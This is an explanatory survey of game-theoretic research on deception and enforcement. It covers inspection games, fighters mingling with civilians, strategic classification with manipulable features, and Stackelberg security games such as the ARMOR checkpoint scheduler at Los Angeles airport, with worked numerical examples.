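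Von Stengel proves the general result, and also that the inspected party ends up no worse off than without the commitment. The proof requires that, at the announced rate, the inspector prefers compliance to violation. A penalty for wrongful rejection can make this condition fail. In this game, the condition holds if the required rate of checking is below *L*/(*L* + *w*). With *L* = 10 and *w* = 5 that limit is 67%, well above the required 45%. With *w* = 15 the limit drops to 40%, below the required rate. The deployer would then lose about 7.3 per signal if it deterred all deception, compared with 6.4 if it made no commitment, so it would rather accept some fakes.

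The adversary must also believe the announcement. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a random device, such as a roulette wheel, whose odds the other side can verify. A thief can't watch a bank draw its random numbers, but an auditor could publish the results. The deployer must also keep some checks in reserve, because the inspected party in von Stengel's model can count the inspections and complies only while some remain. A bank has the same problem when thieves can see that its fraud team is overwhelmed, for example on a holiday weekend.

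Avenhaus considers a different kind of announcement, in which the inspector verifies every case but chooses how easily to raise the alarm. A stricter setting catches more violations but causes more false alarms. At some level of strictness violation stops being profitable, and the inspector's best choice is to announce that level. A rule that capped false alarms below the rate this level produces would therefore make deception profitable, even if the deployer checked every signal and did what it announced.

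### Fighters who hide among civilians

In some conflicts the adversary moves first and the deployer responds to what it sees. In *Human shields* (2026), a talk on work in progress, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys models rebels who choose what share of their fighters to place among civilians ("mingling"). The state then decides how much force to use in populated areas. This is not quite a model of deception, because the fighters aren't necessarily pretending to be civilians, but they exploit the same reluctance to harm protected people.

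Let *r* be the share of fighters who mingle, and let *k* measure how effectively force in populated areas finds and kills them. Let *θ* be the loss the state assigns to each unit of such force, which reflects its reluctance to harm civilians. In the simplest version, both sides know all of these values. Each unit of force brings the state a benefit of *rk*, so the state attacks only if *r* is greater than *θ*/*k*. Mingling keeps fighters safe as long as the state holds back, so the rebels mingle up to that limit, and the threat of attack deters them from exceeding it. The state never attacks, and no civilians die.

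Suppose, again for illustration, that *θ* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.6, so half of the fighters mingle. If the state becomes more reluctant and *θ* rises to 0.45, three-quarters of them mingle. If the state then gets better at picking out fighters and *k* rises to 0.9, the share returns to half. As in the inspection game, a higher penalty for harming the innocent encourages the adversary to deceive, and a better ability to tell people apart discourages it. In this version, the extra mingling deprives the state of a military advantage but causes no deaths.

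Violence is more likely in the model when the rebels don't know *θ*, because they may mingle more than a ruthless state will tolerate, and the state then attacks. Humphreys also assumes that both sides care what civilians believe about the state. More abusive states are more tempted to use violence and reveal themselves when they do, while more moderate states all hold fire, so they remain hard to tell apart. This may give rebels a second reason to mingle, which is to force the state to show how little it values civilian lives.

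Humphreys also examines whether rebels would mingle with civilians because they expect the state to attack, using a version of the model in which the rebels know the state's type and civilians are unsure about both sides. Deliberately drawing fire can benefit the rebels, but only if they care more about reputation than the state does and are relatively popular to begin with. Civilians must also not assume that if the state is humane, the rebels are inhumane. Here too, the adversary gains from the deployer's error, but in this model only under these restrictive conditions.

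Humphreys plans to add a sanction for harming civilians, which would raise the state's cost of force above *θ*. In the talk, Humphreys conjectures that if such sanctions weakened, there would be less mingling and still no violence with full information, but each type of state would use more violence with uncertainty. If that is right, a rule against harming civilians can encourage fighters to mingle with them and still save civilian lives, so an increase in mingling would not prove that the rule had backfired.

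These results are provisional. Humphreys presents no data, and one version of the model is under revision. The result that no violence occurs under full information also assumes that each additional unit of force costs the state the same amount. If each unit costs more than the last, some violence occurs even with full information.

### Players who learn by trial and error

The inspection game also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. A thief rarely knows what a missed fraud costs a bank, particularly if the regulator decides fines case by case. Rauhut and Junker doubt that people can adjust their behaviour so precisely to an opponent's payoffs, and in their laboratory experiments heavier punishment reduced both crime and inspection.

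In the simulations in Ishikawa and Fontanari's *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), citizens and inspectors copy more successful members of their own group instead of calculating their best strategy. With infinitely many players, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles around the equilibrium. With a finite number, chance eventually eliminates one of the options in each group, and it can't return because nobody is left to copy. In the end, either no citizens commit crimes or all of them do.

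In this model, crime is more likely to disappear when the criminal's own penalty is either large or only slightly larger than the gain from crime. The risk that crime takes over is greatest for penalties in between. Tsebelis's claim that punishing the offender has no effect applies to players who have reached equilibrium, and it needn't hold while they are still learning.

The deployer's penalty matters most when inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens. In that case, crime dies out if its initial rate is above the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, which corresponds to *c*/*L*. If crime starts below that threshold, inspections cost more than they return on average, so the few inspectors stop inspecting and everyone turns to crime. A heavier penalty for missed deception lowers the threshold and makes this collapse less likely. Adding a cost for checking genuine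 signals should raise the threshold, though Ishikawa and Fontanari don't model that cost. The collapse is permanent only because inspectors in the model just copy each other, whereas a bank that had stopped checking could start again after its first large loss.

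## Strategic classification: who manipulates when a classifier is hardened

In the inspection game, every signal is either fake or genuine. Many AI systems score evidence that comes in degrees, such as an applicant's income or the wording of an email, and accept anything that scores high enough. People can spend effort or money to raise their scores, and honest people have reasons to do so too. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their own features in this way. In its simplest model, a stricter cut-off leads unqualified people to stop manipulating their features and qualified people to start, and the total amount of manipulation can stay the same.

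### A published rule and the people it judges

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a classifier might learn to count books. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who knew this rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books would then no longer predict much, even though the parents had told no lie.

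The model is a two-step game between a Jury, which designs the classifier, and a Contestant, who represents everyone being classified.

1. The Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Jury knows how features are distributed, who is truly qualified, and the cost *c*(*x*, *y*) of changing features from *x* to *y*.
2. The Contestant sees the classifier and may change *x* to *y*, for a payoff of *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

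The Jury is the leader in a Stackelberg game, so it chooses a classifier before people decide whether to change their features. Moving from rejection to acceptance gains a person 2, so a rejected person changes features only if they can get accepted at a cost below 2. The Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their original features.

How hard it is to find the best classifier depends on the costs of manipulation. In the books example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of the extra books. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For general costs, they prove that even a good approximation is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case almost certainly does not exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness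 result to local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. Both hardness results are for the worst case, and the costs in a real application may be simpler. Still, a rule that required deployers to anticipate manipulation perfectly could involve a calculation that nobody can carry out.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what spammers would lose by changing their messages. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when these estimates were wrong and there was only a little gaming.

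### Moving the cut-off from 60 to 70

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those whose original score is 60 or more are qualified. People will raise their scores by up to 10 points to be accepted, but this does not make them better qualified.

With a cut-off of 60, people who score between 50 and 60 raise their scores and get in. With a cut-off of 70, that group can't reach the cut-off and doesn't try, but people between 60 and 70 now have to raise their scores to get what they deserve. The table shows the results for every 100 people.

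| Cut-off | Unqualified people who alter their scores | Qualified people who alter their scores | Missed deceptions | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 eliminates missed deceptions, but ten in every hundred people still alter their scores. A regulator who counted altered applications would therefore see no improvement, while one who counted missed deceptions would see complete success and overlook the harm to qualified applicants.

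The total stays at ten only because the scores are evenly spread. The people who manipulate are those within 10 points below the cut-off, so the total depends on how many people score in that range. If scores instead follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 15, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 reduces the number of manipulators from about 25 to 16 in every hundred. If the curve is centred on 70, the same change increases the number from about 16 to 25.

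The example also assumes that honest people know the rule and are willing to adapt to it. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, note that the best spam filter in such a model may reach its accuracy only if legitimate senders also rewrite their emails to get past it. They consider this undesirable, so in their own model only the spammers manipulate.

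If qualified people never alter their scores, the stricter cut-off looks much worse, because a cut-off of 70 wrongly rejects the ten people between 60 and 70. A cut-off of 65 misses five deceptions and wrongly rejects five people. Every cut-off from 60 to 70 produces ten errors, and raising it only replaces missed deceptions with wrongful rejections. An ambulance crew that doesn't know what an enemy's software looks for is in the same position as these honest applicants.

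### What qualified people pay

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures the burden on honest people. It defines a classifier's social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to be accepted. In the example, the burden is zero at a cut-off of 60. At 70, a quarter of qualified people must gain 5 points on average, so the burden is 1.25 points per qualified person. At 80 it is 5 points, because the measure includes people for whom the cost is too high to be worthwhile.

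As the threshold rises, accuracy climbs to a single peak and then falls, while the burden on qualified people never falls. Any threshold that is more accurate than the one suited to unmanipulated data also imposes a higher burden. The proof of these results assumes that people who are more likely to be qualified are harder to imitate. In the example, all the thresholds that reasonably balance accuracy against burden lie between 60 and 70. Above 70, the deployer loses accuracy and the burden on qualified people rises.

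A deployer that is penalized only for missed deceptions may still set the cut-off above 70. Suppose it doesn't know whether acceptance is worth 10 points or 20. Only a cut-off of 80 or higher guarantees that no unqualified person gets in. If acceptance turns out to be worth 10 points, a cut-off of 80 wrongly rejects a quarter of all qualified people.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If some people can raise their scores by only 5 points, a cut-off of 70 excludes those who score between 60 and 65, even though they are qualified. Milli and colleagues consider two ways one group can be disadvantaged and find that the gap in burden widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrate this with data on FICO scores, which US lenders use to judge borrowers.

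### When people really improve

Some of the effort a strict rule demands may be worthwhile. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, contrasts a student who changes schools to get a better class ranking with one who studies harder. Both respond to the admissions rule, but only the second becomes a better candidate.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use only features with a causal effect on the outcome. A borrower's income may directly affect whether the loan gets repaid, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on social background. Under certain conditions, such a classifier makes no errors once people have responded to it. Hidden factors must leave the outcome uncertain only within a limited range, and people must be able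 to move out of that range.

Suppose the score measures a skill that people can learn. Everyone at 70 or above is qualified, nobody below 60 is, and between 60 and 70 qualification depends on something the classifier can't detect. A cut-off of 70 leads people in the uncertain range to study until they reach 70, when all of them are qualified. If acceptance becomes valuable enough that people will study to gain 20 points, those who start at 50 also reach 70, and the classifier still makes no errors. If people could fake the score instead, the same increase in the value of acceptance would let in ten unqualified people in every hundred.

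Góis and colleagues argue that applicants can also be better off in the long run under a rule that anticipates their response, whereas Milli and colleagues found only a cost because their model does not let applicants really improve. The newer theory has been tested only on synthetic data. It also offers little against many of the adversaries that robustness requirements are meant to stop, such as card thieves, who cannot become legitimate account holders through real improvement.

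### Manipulation that affects other people

The models so far treat each person's decision separately, but one person's manipulation can affect others. For example, if every parent buys an attic full of books, books become expensive. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2025) includes such effects. If a few applicants from one school falsely claim to be top of their class, the university may not notice, but if many do, it may audit all the applications from that school.

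In their model, people's payoffs fall when others manipulate, so everyone has to consider what everyone else will do. They prove that the outcome is unique, and that a computer can find it efficiently, if three conditions hold:

- The cost of manipulating grows with the square of the change.
- Any two people impose equal costs on each other.
- The total cost that others impose grows smoothly and at a non-decreasing rate as people manipulate more.

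In one example, a bank becomes stricter as borrowers inflate their applications. The cost to each of two borrowers is the square of their combined manipulation. With illustrative numbers, a borrower who would inflate a figure by 60 points if alone inflates it by only 20 if a second borrower is making the same calculation. The presence of other manipulators therefore discourages manipulation, but an honest borrower also bears a cost when only the other one cheats.

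The condition that people harm each other equally fits applicants competing for places better than it fits fraud. A thief who poses as a customer harms real customers by provoking stricter checks, but their presence helps the thief by making the thief harder to detect.

### Who moves first

In Hardt's model, the deployer always moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adjust to it, so the filter's owner leads. Spammers lead if the owner retrains the filter every few hours and they change their emails once a week, because they have to anticipate how the filter will respond. Ride-share drivers have done something similar by signing off together to create a shortage, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise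 fares, and signing back on.

Both sides can do better when the people being classified lead. In one of the paper's examples, a decision-maker predicts an outcome from features that people can shift by a limited amount. Suppose the right weight for a feature is 1 when people are honest, and people can shift that feature by up to 2 units.

| Who leads | Size of the shift | Weight on the feature | People's gain | Decision-maker's avoidable loss |
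|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People being classified | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker moves first, people shift the feature as far as they can, so the decision-maker gives it very little weight. When people move first, they shift it less than they could, because the retrained model would give the feature less weight after a larger shift. If people can shift the feature by no more than 1 unit, the order makes no difference.

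Moving first helped the deployer in the inspection game because the deployer committed to a probability of checking, whereas the decision-maker here commits to a fixed rule. Requiring new approval before each update, as the Pentagon's directive does for some modified weapons, slows the deployer down and could therefore force it to move first with a fixed rule when it would do better to move second.

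However, the benefit of following depends on people holding back, and the model treats everyone being classified as a single player. The drivers could coordinate to hold back, but one spammer among thousands has little reason to, because the filter will be retrained on the other spammers' emails anyway.

### Giving less weight to evidence that people can fake

A deployer can also change how strongly its decision depends on the evidence. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that the deployer should commit to relying on manipulable data less than the data seem to justify.

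In their model, a designer wants to learn a person's natural level *η* but sees only *x* = *η* + *mβγ*. Here *β* is the weight the designer's rule gives *x*, *γ* is the person's skill at gaming, and *m* measures how easy the data are to manipulate. For a search engine, *η* would be a website's true relevance and *γ* its owner's skill at search optimisation. A higher weight makes everyone with a positive *γ* manipulate more. Because people differ in *γ*, the designer can't just subtract the manipulation.

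In the two economists' example, *m* and the variances of *η* and *γ* are all 1, and the two traits are uncorrelated. If the designer chooses the best constant for the rule, the average squared error is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term is the error from underusing the data, and the second is the error from the noise that gaming adds.

| Designer's approach | Weight *β* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
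| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume that nobody will manipulate | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep re-estimating until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 is the best response to the data it produces, so reducing it slightly adds almost no error. The reduction also discourages gaming, which makes the data more informative. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces manipulation by about 13%. Unlike the stricter cut-off, this change leads everyone who was inflating their data to inflate it less.

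The designer will be tempted to abandon the commitment, because once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, re-estimating the weight would give 0.74. In a competitive market, a bank that resisted would lose out to rivals that didn't, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve the outcome. A robustness requirement could do this by capping the weight on data that people can easily manipulate. A rule requiring banks to use their current data as accurately as possible would have the opposite effect. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a related method in a field experiment in Kenya.

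The result holds only if people differ in their skill at gaming. It can reverse if the designer wants to reward that skill, as a university might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in its courses.

### A test that passes some unqualified people on purpose

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta (2022) study how best to design a test when people can secretly falsify what it measures. One of their examples is a car maker that installs a defeat device, which lowers a car's emissions only during testing. They find that the best test sets a standard stricter than the real requirement. It also gives some non-compliant cases a chance of passing, so that they have no reason to falsify.

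The cut-off of 70 in the earlier example is the simplest case. It is stricter than the real requirement of 60, but it works because qualified people below 70 falsify their scores to meet it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it corrects errors that the strict standard would otherwise cause. When falsifying is as hard as in that example, the test doesn't need to pass anyone unqualified.

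Now suppose that faking becomes much easier, so that people will raise their scores by up to 50 points to be accepted, and that lowering a score takes almost no effort. Even a cut-off of 100, the top of the scale, lets in everyone who starts between 50 and 60, which means ten missed deceptions per hundred people.

The best test passes everyone who shows a score of 100. For lower scores, the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at 50. Someone with a score of 55 has a 10% chance of passing honestly, which is worth 5 points. Faking a score of 100 would take 45 points off a prize worth 50, leaving the same 5, so the person gains nothing by faking. Qualified people raise their scores to 100 and pass. Unqualified people with scores between 50 and 60 show their real scores, and on average a tenth of them pass, so the number accepted falls from ten per hundred to one.

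A rule that allows no missed deceptions would forbid this test. To comply, the tester must ensure that someone just below 60 can't gain by faking a score of 100. Faking that score uses up about 40 of the 50 points that acceptance is worth, so a score of 100 can give at most an 80% chance of passing. One in five qualified people then fails. The table compares the options per hundred people, counting every unqualified person who passes as a missed deception.

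| Test | Missed deceptions | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 100 passes, nobody below does | 10 | 0 |
| 80% chance at 100, no chance for anyone unqualified | 0 | 8 |
| 90% chance at 100, small chances for people from 55 to 60 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Everyone at 100 passes, small chances for people from 50 to 60 | 1 | 0 |

Accepting one unqualified person in every 400 people tested halves the number of wrongful rejections. Suppose a missed deception is as bad as eight wrongful rejections. Then the zero rule and the test that passes everyone at 100 each do as much harm as eight wrongful rejections per hundred people, while the test with a 90% chance does as much harm as six. Giving missed deceptions more weight should make the tester stricter, but in this example zero missed deceptions is the best target only if no number of wrongful rejections could outweigh one missed deception.

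These results assume that people who are indifferent between options choose the one the tester prefers. The tester can give qualified people a definite reason to aim for 100 by making lower scores less likely to pass.

If faking becomes easier still, the best test must also fail some qualified people. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 points, and the tester's gain or loss from passing someone is proportional to how far that person's true score is from 60. Under the formula, qualified people then pass 80% of the time, and an unqualified person's chance of passing rises from zero at a true score of 20 to 40% just below 60. If faking takes no effort, no test of this kind gives the tester any information, and the tester can do no better than accept everyone or reject everyone unless it has a way to detect falsification. A transponder code that anyone can copy is close to this case.

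The test also works only if unqualified people have a reason to come forward honestly. It makes sense to give one to a car maker whose vehicle narrowly misses an emissions standard, or to a borrower just below a lending threshold, but a bank can't sensibly offer a thief a small chance of success for admitting to being one.

### Adding audits to the classifier

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) combines a scoring rule with the audits used in inspection games. In the simplest version of the model, the expected cost of faking a feature is the cost of the fake plus the chance of detection multiplied by what the faker loses if caught. People fake only when the lowest expected cost of faking is less than the cost of qualifying honestly and faking leaves them better off than giving up.

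In the paper's running example, a loan applicant can earn a credential, fake an income figure or misreport assets. These lower the applicant's utility by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and getting caught lowers it by 2 compared with being accepted. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, misreporting assets has a total expected loss of 0.3, so the applicant does that. If it detects 40%, that loss rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. Detection rates of 20% for assets and 15% for income would have been just enough to make earning the credential as good for the applicant as faking.

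Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when false accusations count against welfare, welfare peaks at the level of auditing that just deters gaming. Auditing beyond that level deters nobody else and leads to more false accusations. When applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught, the lender's best uniform audit rate still leaves some of them gaming. So a regulator who found a few successful fakes could not conclude from them alone that the lender was auditing too little.

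The lender and society can also disagree about how to deter gaming. Rare audits with harsh penalties can deter applicants as effectively as frequent audits with mild ones. A lender that isn't harmed by false accusations prefers rare audits and harsh penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent audits and mild penalties.

### Where the models stop

According to Podimata, most of this literature assumes that people know the decision rule and choose the best response to it, and that the designer knows their costs and what acceptance is worth to them. In practice, fraudsters seldom know exactly how a bank scores payments. Researchers have proposed several models of partial knowledge, but none has become standard. Keeping a rule secret doesn't always keep people from learning it, since Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions.

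The designer most needs to know the costs of manipulation when a rule leaves no room for error, as with the deployer who had to choose a cut-off of 80 to be safe. Dong and colleagues don't assume the designer knows these costs, and instead let the classifier learn from how people respond. For a broad family of cost functions, its average performance approaches that of the best fixed classifier. But the designer must find out after every decision whether the person was genuine, which a bank may never be able to do if it blocks the payment.

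The models also assume that people want to be accepted, or at least to get a better score. Some researchers train classifiers against opponents with other limited aims, but none of the models above includes someone who wants to cause damage. In the first example, suppose a saboteur can secretly take 10 points off another person's score, and the victim can then raise it by up to 10 points. With a cut-off of 60, every qualified victim can recover and get in, but with a cut-off of 70, those who started between 60 and 70 can't. The saboteur can therefore shut out any of these people, who make up ten in every hundred, when the cut-off is high enough to keep out every faker.

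## Security deployment: patrols, secrecy and attackers who mislead the defender's model

Many deployers have too few guards or checks to cover every place they need to protect, so extra protection in one place leaves another more exposed. Stackelberg security games model this problem. A defender commits to guarding each target a certain share of the time. The attacker knows these shares, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and picks the target with the highest expected gain. The guards could be police patrols or fraud analysts who review payments from different channels.

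### One patrol and two terminals

Suppose one patrol covers two airport terminals. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker at Terminal 1 and 5 at Terminal 2, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the patrol guards Terminal 1 a share *x* of the time and Terminal 2 the rest, an attack is worth 10(1 − *x*) on average at Terminal 1 and 5*x* at Terminal 2. Both are worth 3.33 when *x* is two-thirds. Any other schedule gives the attacker more at one of the terminals.

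Now suppose a rule penalizes the defender only for losses at Terminal 2. The defender can raise the patrol's share there from 33% to 35%. An attack then earns 3.25 at Terminal 2 and 3.5 at Terminal 1, so the attacker chooses Terminal 1. The defender incurs no penalty, but the attacker gains slightly more than before. The rule also gives the defender no reason to stop at 35%, since keeping the patrol at Terminal 2 permanently would avoid the penalty too, even though the attacker would then gain 10 at Terminal 1.

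The rule can even cause an attack that the original schedule would have deterred. If we subtract 3.4 from the attacker's payoff for mounting an attack, neither terminal is worth attacking under the two-thirds schedule, but Terminal 1 becomes worth attacking once its share of the patrol falls to 65%.

A fine that is the same for every successful attack, at either terminal, also steers attacks towards Terminal 1. Under the two-thirds schedule, attacks succeed a third of the time at Terminal 1 and two-thirds of the time at Terminal 2, so the defender would rather face them at Terminal 1. The defender can arrange this by guarding Terminal 2 very slightly more.

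Both penalties only change where the patrol goes. Adding a second patrol on half the days would halve the attacker's best expected gain, to 1.67, provided the attacker can't tell which days those are. So a requirement that covers one target reduces attacks overall only if the deployer responds by adding protection instead of moving it.

### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this model to schedule vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November they began using it to schedule dog patrols in the terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program, called ARMOR, short for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes. Before ARMOR, the police rotated checkpoints in a fixed order that an observer could have learned.

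ARMOR uses estimates of how much damage an attack by each route could do and how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker, which is less likely in heavy traffic. It also assigns a probability to each of several types of attacker, such as a well-financed group or an amateur. From these it calculates the best probability for each combination of checkpoints, then draws one combination at random using those probabilities. With two checkpoints for three roads, for example, it might choose the two most important roads 70% of the time and each other pair 15% of the time. Officers can override the result, but the program warns them if they are undoing the randomization.

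Within the model, ARMOR's schedules did much better than assigning dog teams to terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, three teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six assigned with equal probability scored −1.47. These scores assume that attackers have the aims and knowledge specified in the model, so they aren't evidence of whether the model describes real attackers.

The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Pita and colleagues report that police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people driving weapons into the airport, but caution that "this is not a controlled experiment per se". In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) list seven stops in January 2009 that found firearms. They add that a bigger budget had let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one, which would probably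 have produced more seizures under any schedule.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations had no effective measure of deterrence, of what the system cost, or of any delays to travellers. The authorities considered arrest statistics sensitive, so researchers could not get the ones they needed to compare checkpoints with other security methods. The evaluators also count it as a success for ARMOR if an attack moves elsewhere, since the system's job is to protect one airport. That standard is reasonable for the airport police, but a regulator responsible for every airport would need to know where the attack went.

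### Attackers who pretend to want something else

ARMOR's designers asked security experts to estimate attackers' aims. A defender could instead infer those aims from past attacks, but then attackers have a reason to behave as if they wanted something else.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 at the first and 1 at the second. A defender who knows this guards the first target three-quarters of the time, and the attacker gains 0.75 on average. If the attacker acts as though both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to split its time evenly. This raises the attacker's true average gain to 1.5 and the defender's average loss from 0.25 to 0.5.

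An attacker who can imitate any set of aims provably does best by getting the defender to play its maximin strategy, which limits the defender's losses against the worst possible attacker. The defender can calculate this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it has gained nothing from the data it collected.

The defender's maximin strategy depends on what it stands to lose at each target, so a penalty that changes those losses can change the strategy. In the terminal example, suppose that the defender's losses are 10 and 5, the same as the attacker's gains. Its maximin strategy is then the two-thirds schedule, which it would use against this attacker anyway, so the attacker has no reason to lie. If the defender instead cares only about a flat fine for each successful attack, regardless of the harm, its maximin strategy is an even split. The attacker then has a reason to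 lie, because pretending to value the terminals equally can raise its average gain from 3.33 to 5.

As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a fixed rule for turning what it learns into a schedule. In their example, whenever the defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive, it could guard the first target 50% of the time and the second 49%. An attacker who really valued them equally would then attack the second target. An impostor has to do the same to keep up the pretence and earns only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it could earn honestly.

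This works only if the attacker keeps up the pretense. An impostor who suddenly attacked the first target would earn 1.5 on average. That would expose the deception, but someone planning a single large attack may not care.

For a finite list of possible attackers, the researchers give a fast algorithm that finds the best policy, under which no attacker has a reason to lie. In simulations with randomly generated attackers, a defender that ignored manipulation lost very little. It lost much more when the list always included an attacker whose aims were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other attackers could then benefit from imitating that one. The best policy avoided most of that loss. The model leaves out what an attacker gives up while it builds a false record, so it may overstate how often attackers benefit from lying.

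*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to poaching. When animals in one conservation area fetch high prices, rangers should patrol it three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average payoff of zero. If the poacher instead behaves as if prices were equal in both areas, the rangers split their time evenly and the poacher earns 1. The rangers can prevent this by shifting the even split slightly, so that a poacher who really faced equal prices would go to the second area. A poacher pretending to face equal prices would have to go there too and would lose a third of a point on average, so behaving honestly is better. If the two kinds of poacher are equally likely, this gives the rangers an average payoff of 0.2475, compared with zero under the best single schedule for both.

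Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best set of schedules is NP-hard in general. The deceiver's problem is easier. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a player who knows the leader's payoffs can quickly calculate which false preferences to display. Fines are part of a deployer's payoffs, so a published scale of fines would help an attacker calculate this. However, the deception can't push the leader's payoff below what the leader's maximin strategy guarantees.

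### Attackers who set a pattern and then break it

In these models the attacker keeps up one pretence indefinitely. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) instead studies deceivers who establish a pattern and then break it, like a pool shark who plays badly until someone bets money. The deceiver's opponent learns by counting how often the deceiver has taken each action.

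The terminal example shows how much this kind of learning can hurt the defender. Suppose that each day the defender guards the terminal with the higher total from past attacks, counting 10 for each attack on Terminal 1 and 5 for each attack on Terminal 2. The attacker can predict this and attack the other terminal. After the first few days, attacks follow a repeating cycle of one at Terminal 1 and two at Terminal 2, and every one succeeds. The attacker earns 20 every three days, or 6.67 per attack, which is twice what they would earn if the defender ignored the record and kept to the two-thirds schedule.

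Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus as how much more the deceiver gains from such tactics than from announcing the best fixed set of probabilities and keeping to them. In this example the bonus is 3.33 per attack. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large in some games and is zero in others, for instance when the opponent has one action that is best whatever the deceiver does.

The paper also proves that finding a nearly optimal sequence of deceptive actions is NP-hard in general. This gives a defender only limited protection, because an attacker may profit from a simple sequence that is far from optimal, and the cycle above has only three steps. The choice of learning method offers better protection, since earlier work cited in the paper identifies learning rules under which the deceiver gets no bonus.

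### Attackers who make mistakes

Security games usually assume that the attacker calculates perfectly and, if several targets look equally good, chooses the one the defender prefers. Under that assumption, the airport police would expect a flat fine to lead to attacks at Terminal 1, where a third succeed. If attackers who see no difference between the terminals toss a coin instead, half go to Terminal 2 and the overall success rate is 50%. A tiny change to the schedule would redirect an attacker who calculates perfectly, but not one who barely notices small differences.

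Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, study this problem in a setting where the defender deceives attackers by placing decoys on a computer network. They compare the standard placement with one designed for attackers who usually, but not always, pick the more rewarding target. The networks are simulated but use real software vulnerabilities.

The new placement did better in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, and assumed and actual attacker precision. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test that varied the game's payoffs. In the main game, with 16 machines, the defender scored about −77, and the new placement improved the score by 0.03 to 0.49 points, or less than 1%. The standard method's assumption that ties break in the defender's favor mattered much more under an older way of scoring the vulnerabilities, where the method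 predicted a score of about −63 but the defender got about −80.

The new placement lost narrowly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to attackers who concentrated on the best target. The game is also played only once, so attackers never learn to recognise decoys. Even so, the results are a reason to test defences against imperfect attackers as well as ideal ones. On a smaller network, the defender's best possible score was −51.2 against a moderately error-prone attacker, compared with −48.9 against the standard model's perfect attacker.

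### When to keep patrols secret

Taylor and colleagues argue that publicity does not weaken ARMOR, because its schedules are already designed for attackers who watch the patrols. In the terminal example, if the defender loses what the attacker gains, the two-thirds schedule is best whether or not the attacker can observe it.

Whether the attacker can observe the defender's schedule matters more when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that commitment lets a defender choose a schedule that is not its best response to the attack it expects, to draw the attacker towards an option that suits the defender better. This works only if the attacker sees the schedule. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) raises the concern that real attackers may not see it, which leaves the defender unsure whether to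 play as a leader.

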